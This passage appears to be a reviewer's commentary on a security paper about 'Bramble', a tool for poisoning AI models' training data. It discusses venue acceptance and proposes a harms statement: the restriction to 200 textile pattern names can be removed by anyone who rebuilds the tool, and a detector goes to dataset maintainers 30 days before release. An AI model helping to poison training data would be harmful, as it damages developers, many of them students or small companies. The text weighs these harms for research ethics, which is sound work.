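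None of this would justify rejecting the paper outright. USENIX could accept it on condition that a shepherd approves a restricted word list, an earlier warning and a new statement. At IEEE S&P, the team would be in more trouble, because reviewers there have to decide on the basis of the original submission and the rebuttal. In either case, the paragraph on harms needs the most work. A stronger version might read:

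> Bramble makes it easier for anyone to poison a model, including people who want to damage a rival's product. In a trial, 6 of 10 programmers built a working copy from the paper within a week, and all 10 could use the finished program within an hour. Because the finished program is so much easier to use than to rebuild, the team limited it to the names of 200 textile patterns. Somebody who rebuilds it from the paper can leave out this limit, and the team can't prevent that. Bramble will mostly harm developers who don't filter their data, many of whom are students or small companies. The team will give dataset maintainers a free detector 30 days before releasing the program. Large companies will probably use the detector too, which will make Bramble a weaker deterrent. The team accepts this because most of the designers it interviewed mainly wanted companies to leave their work out of training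 data.
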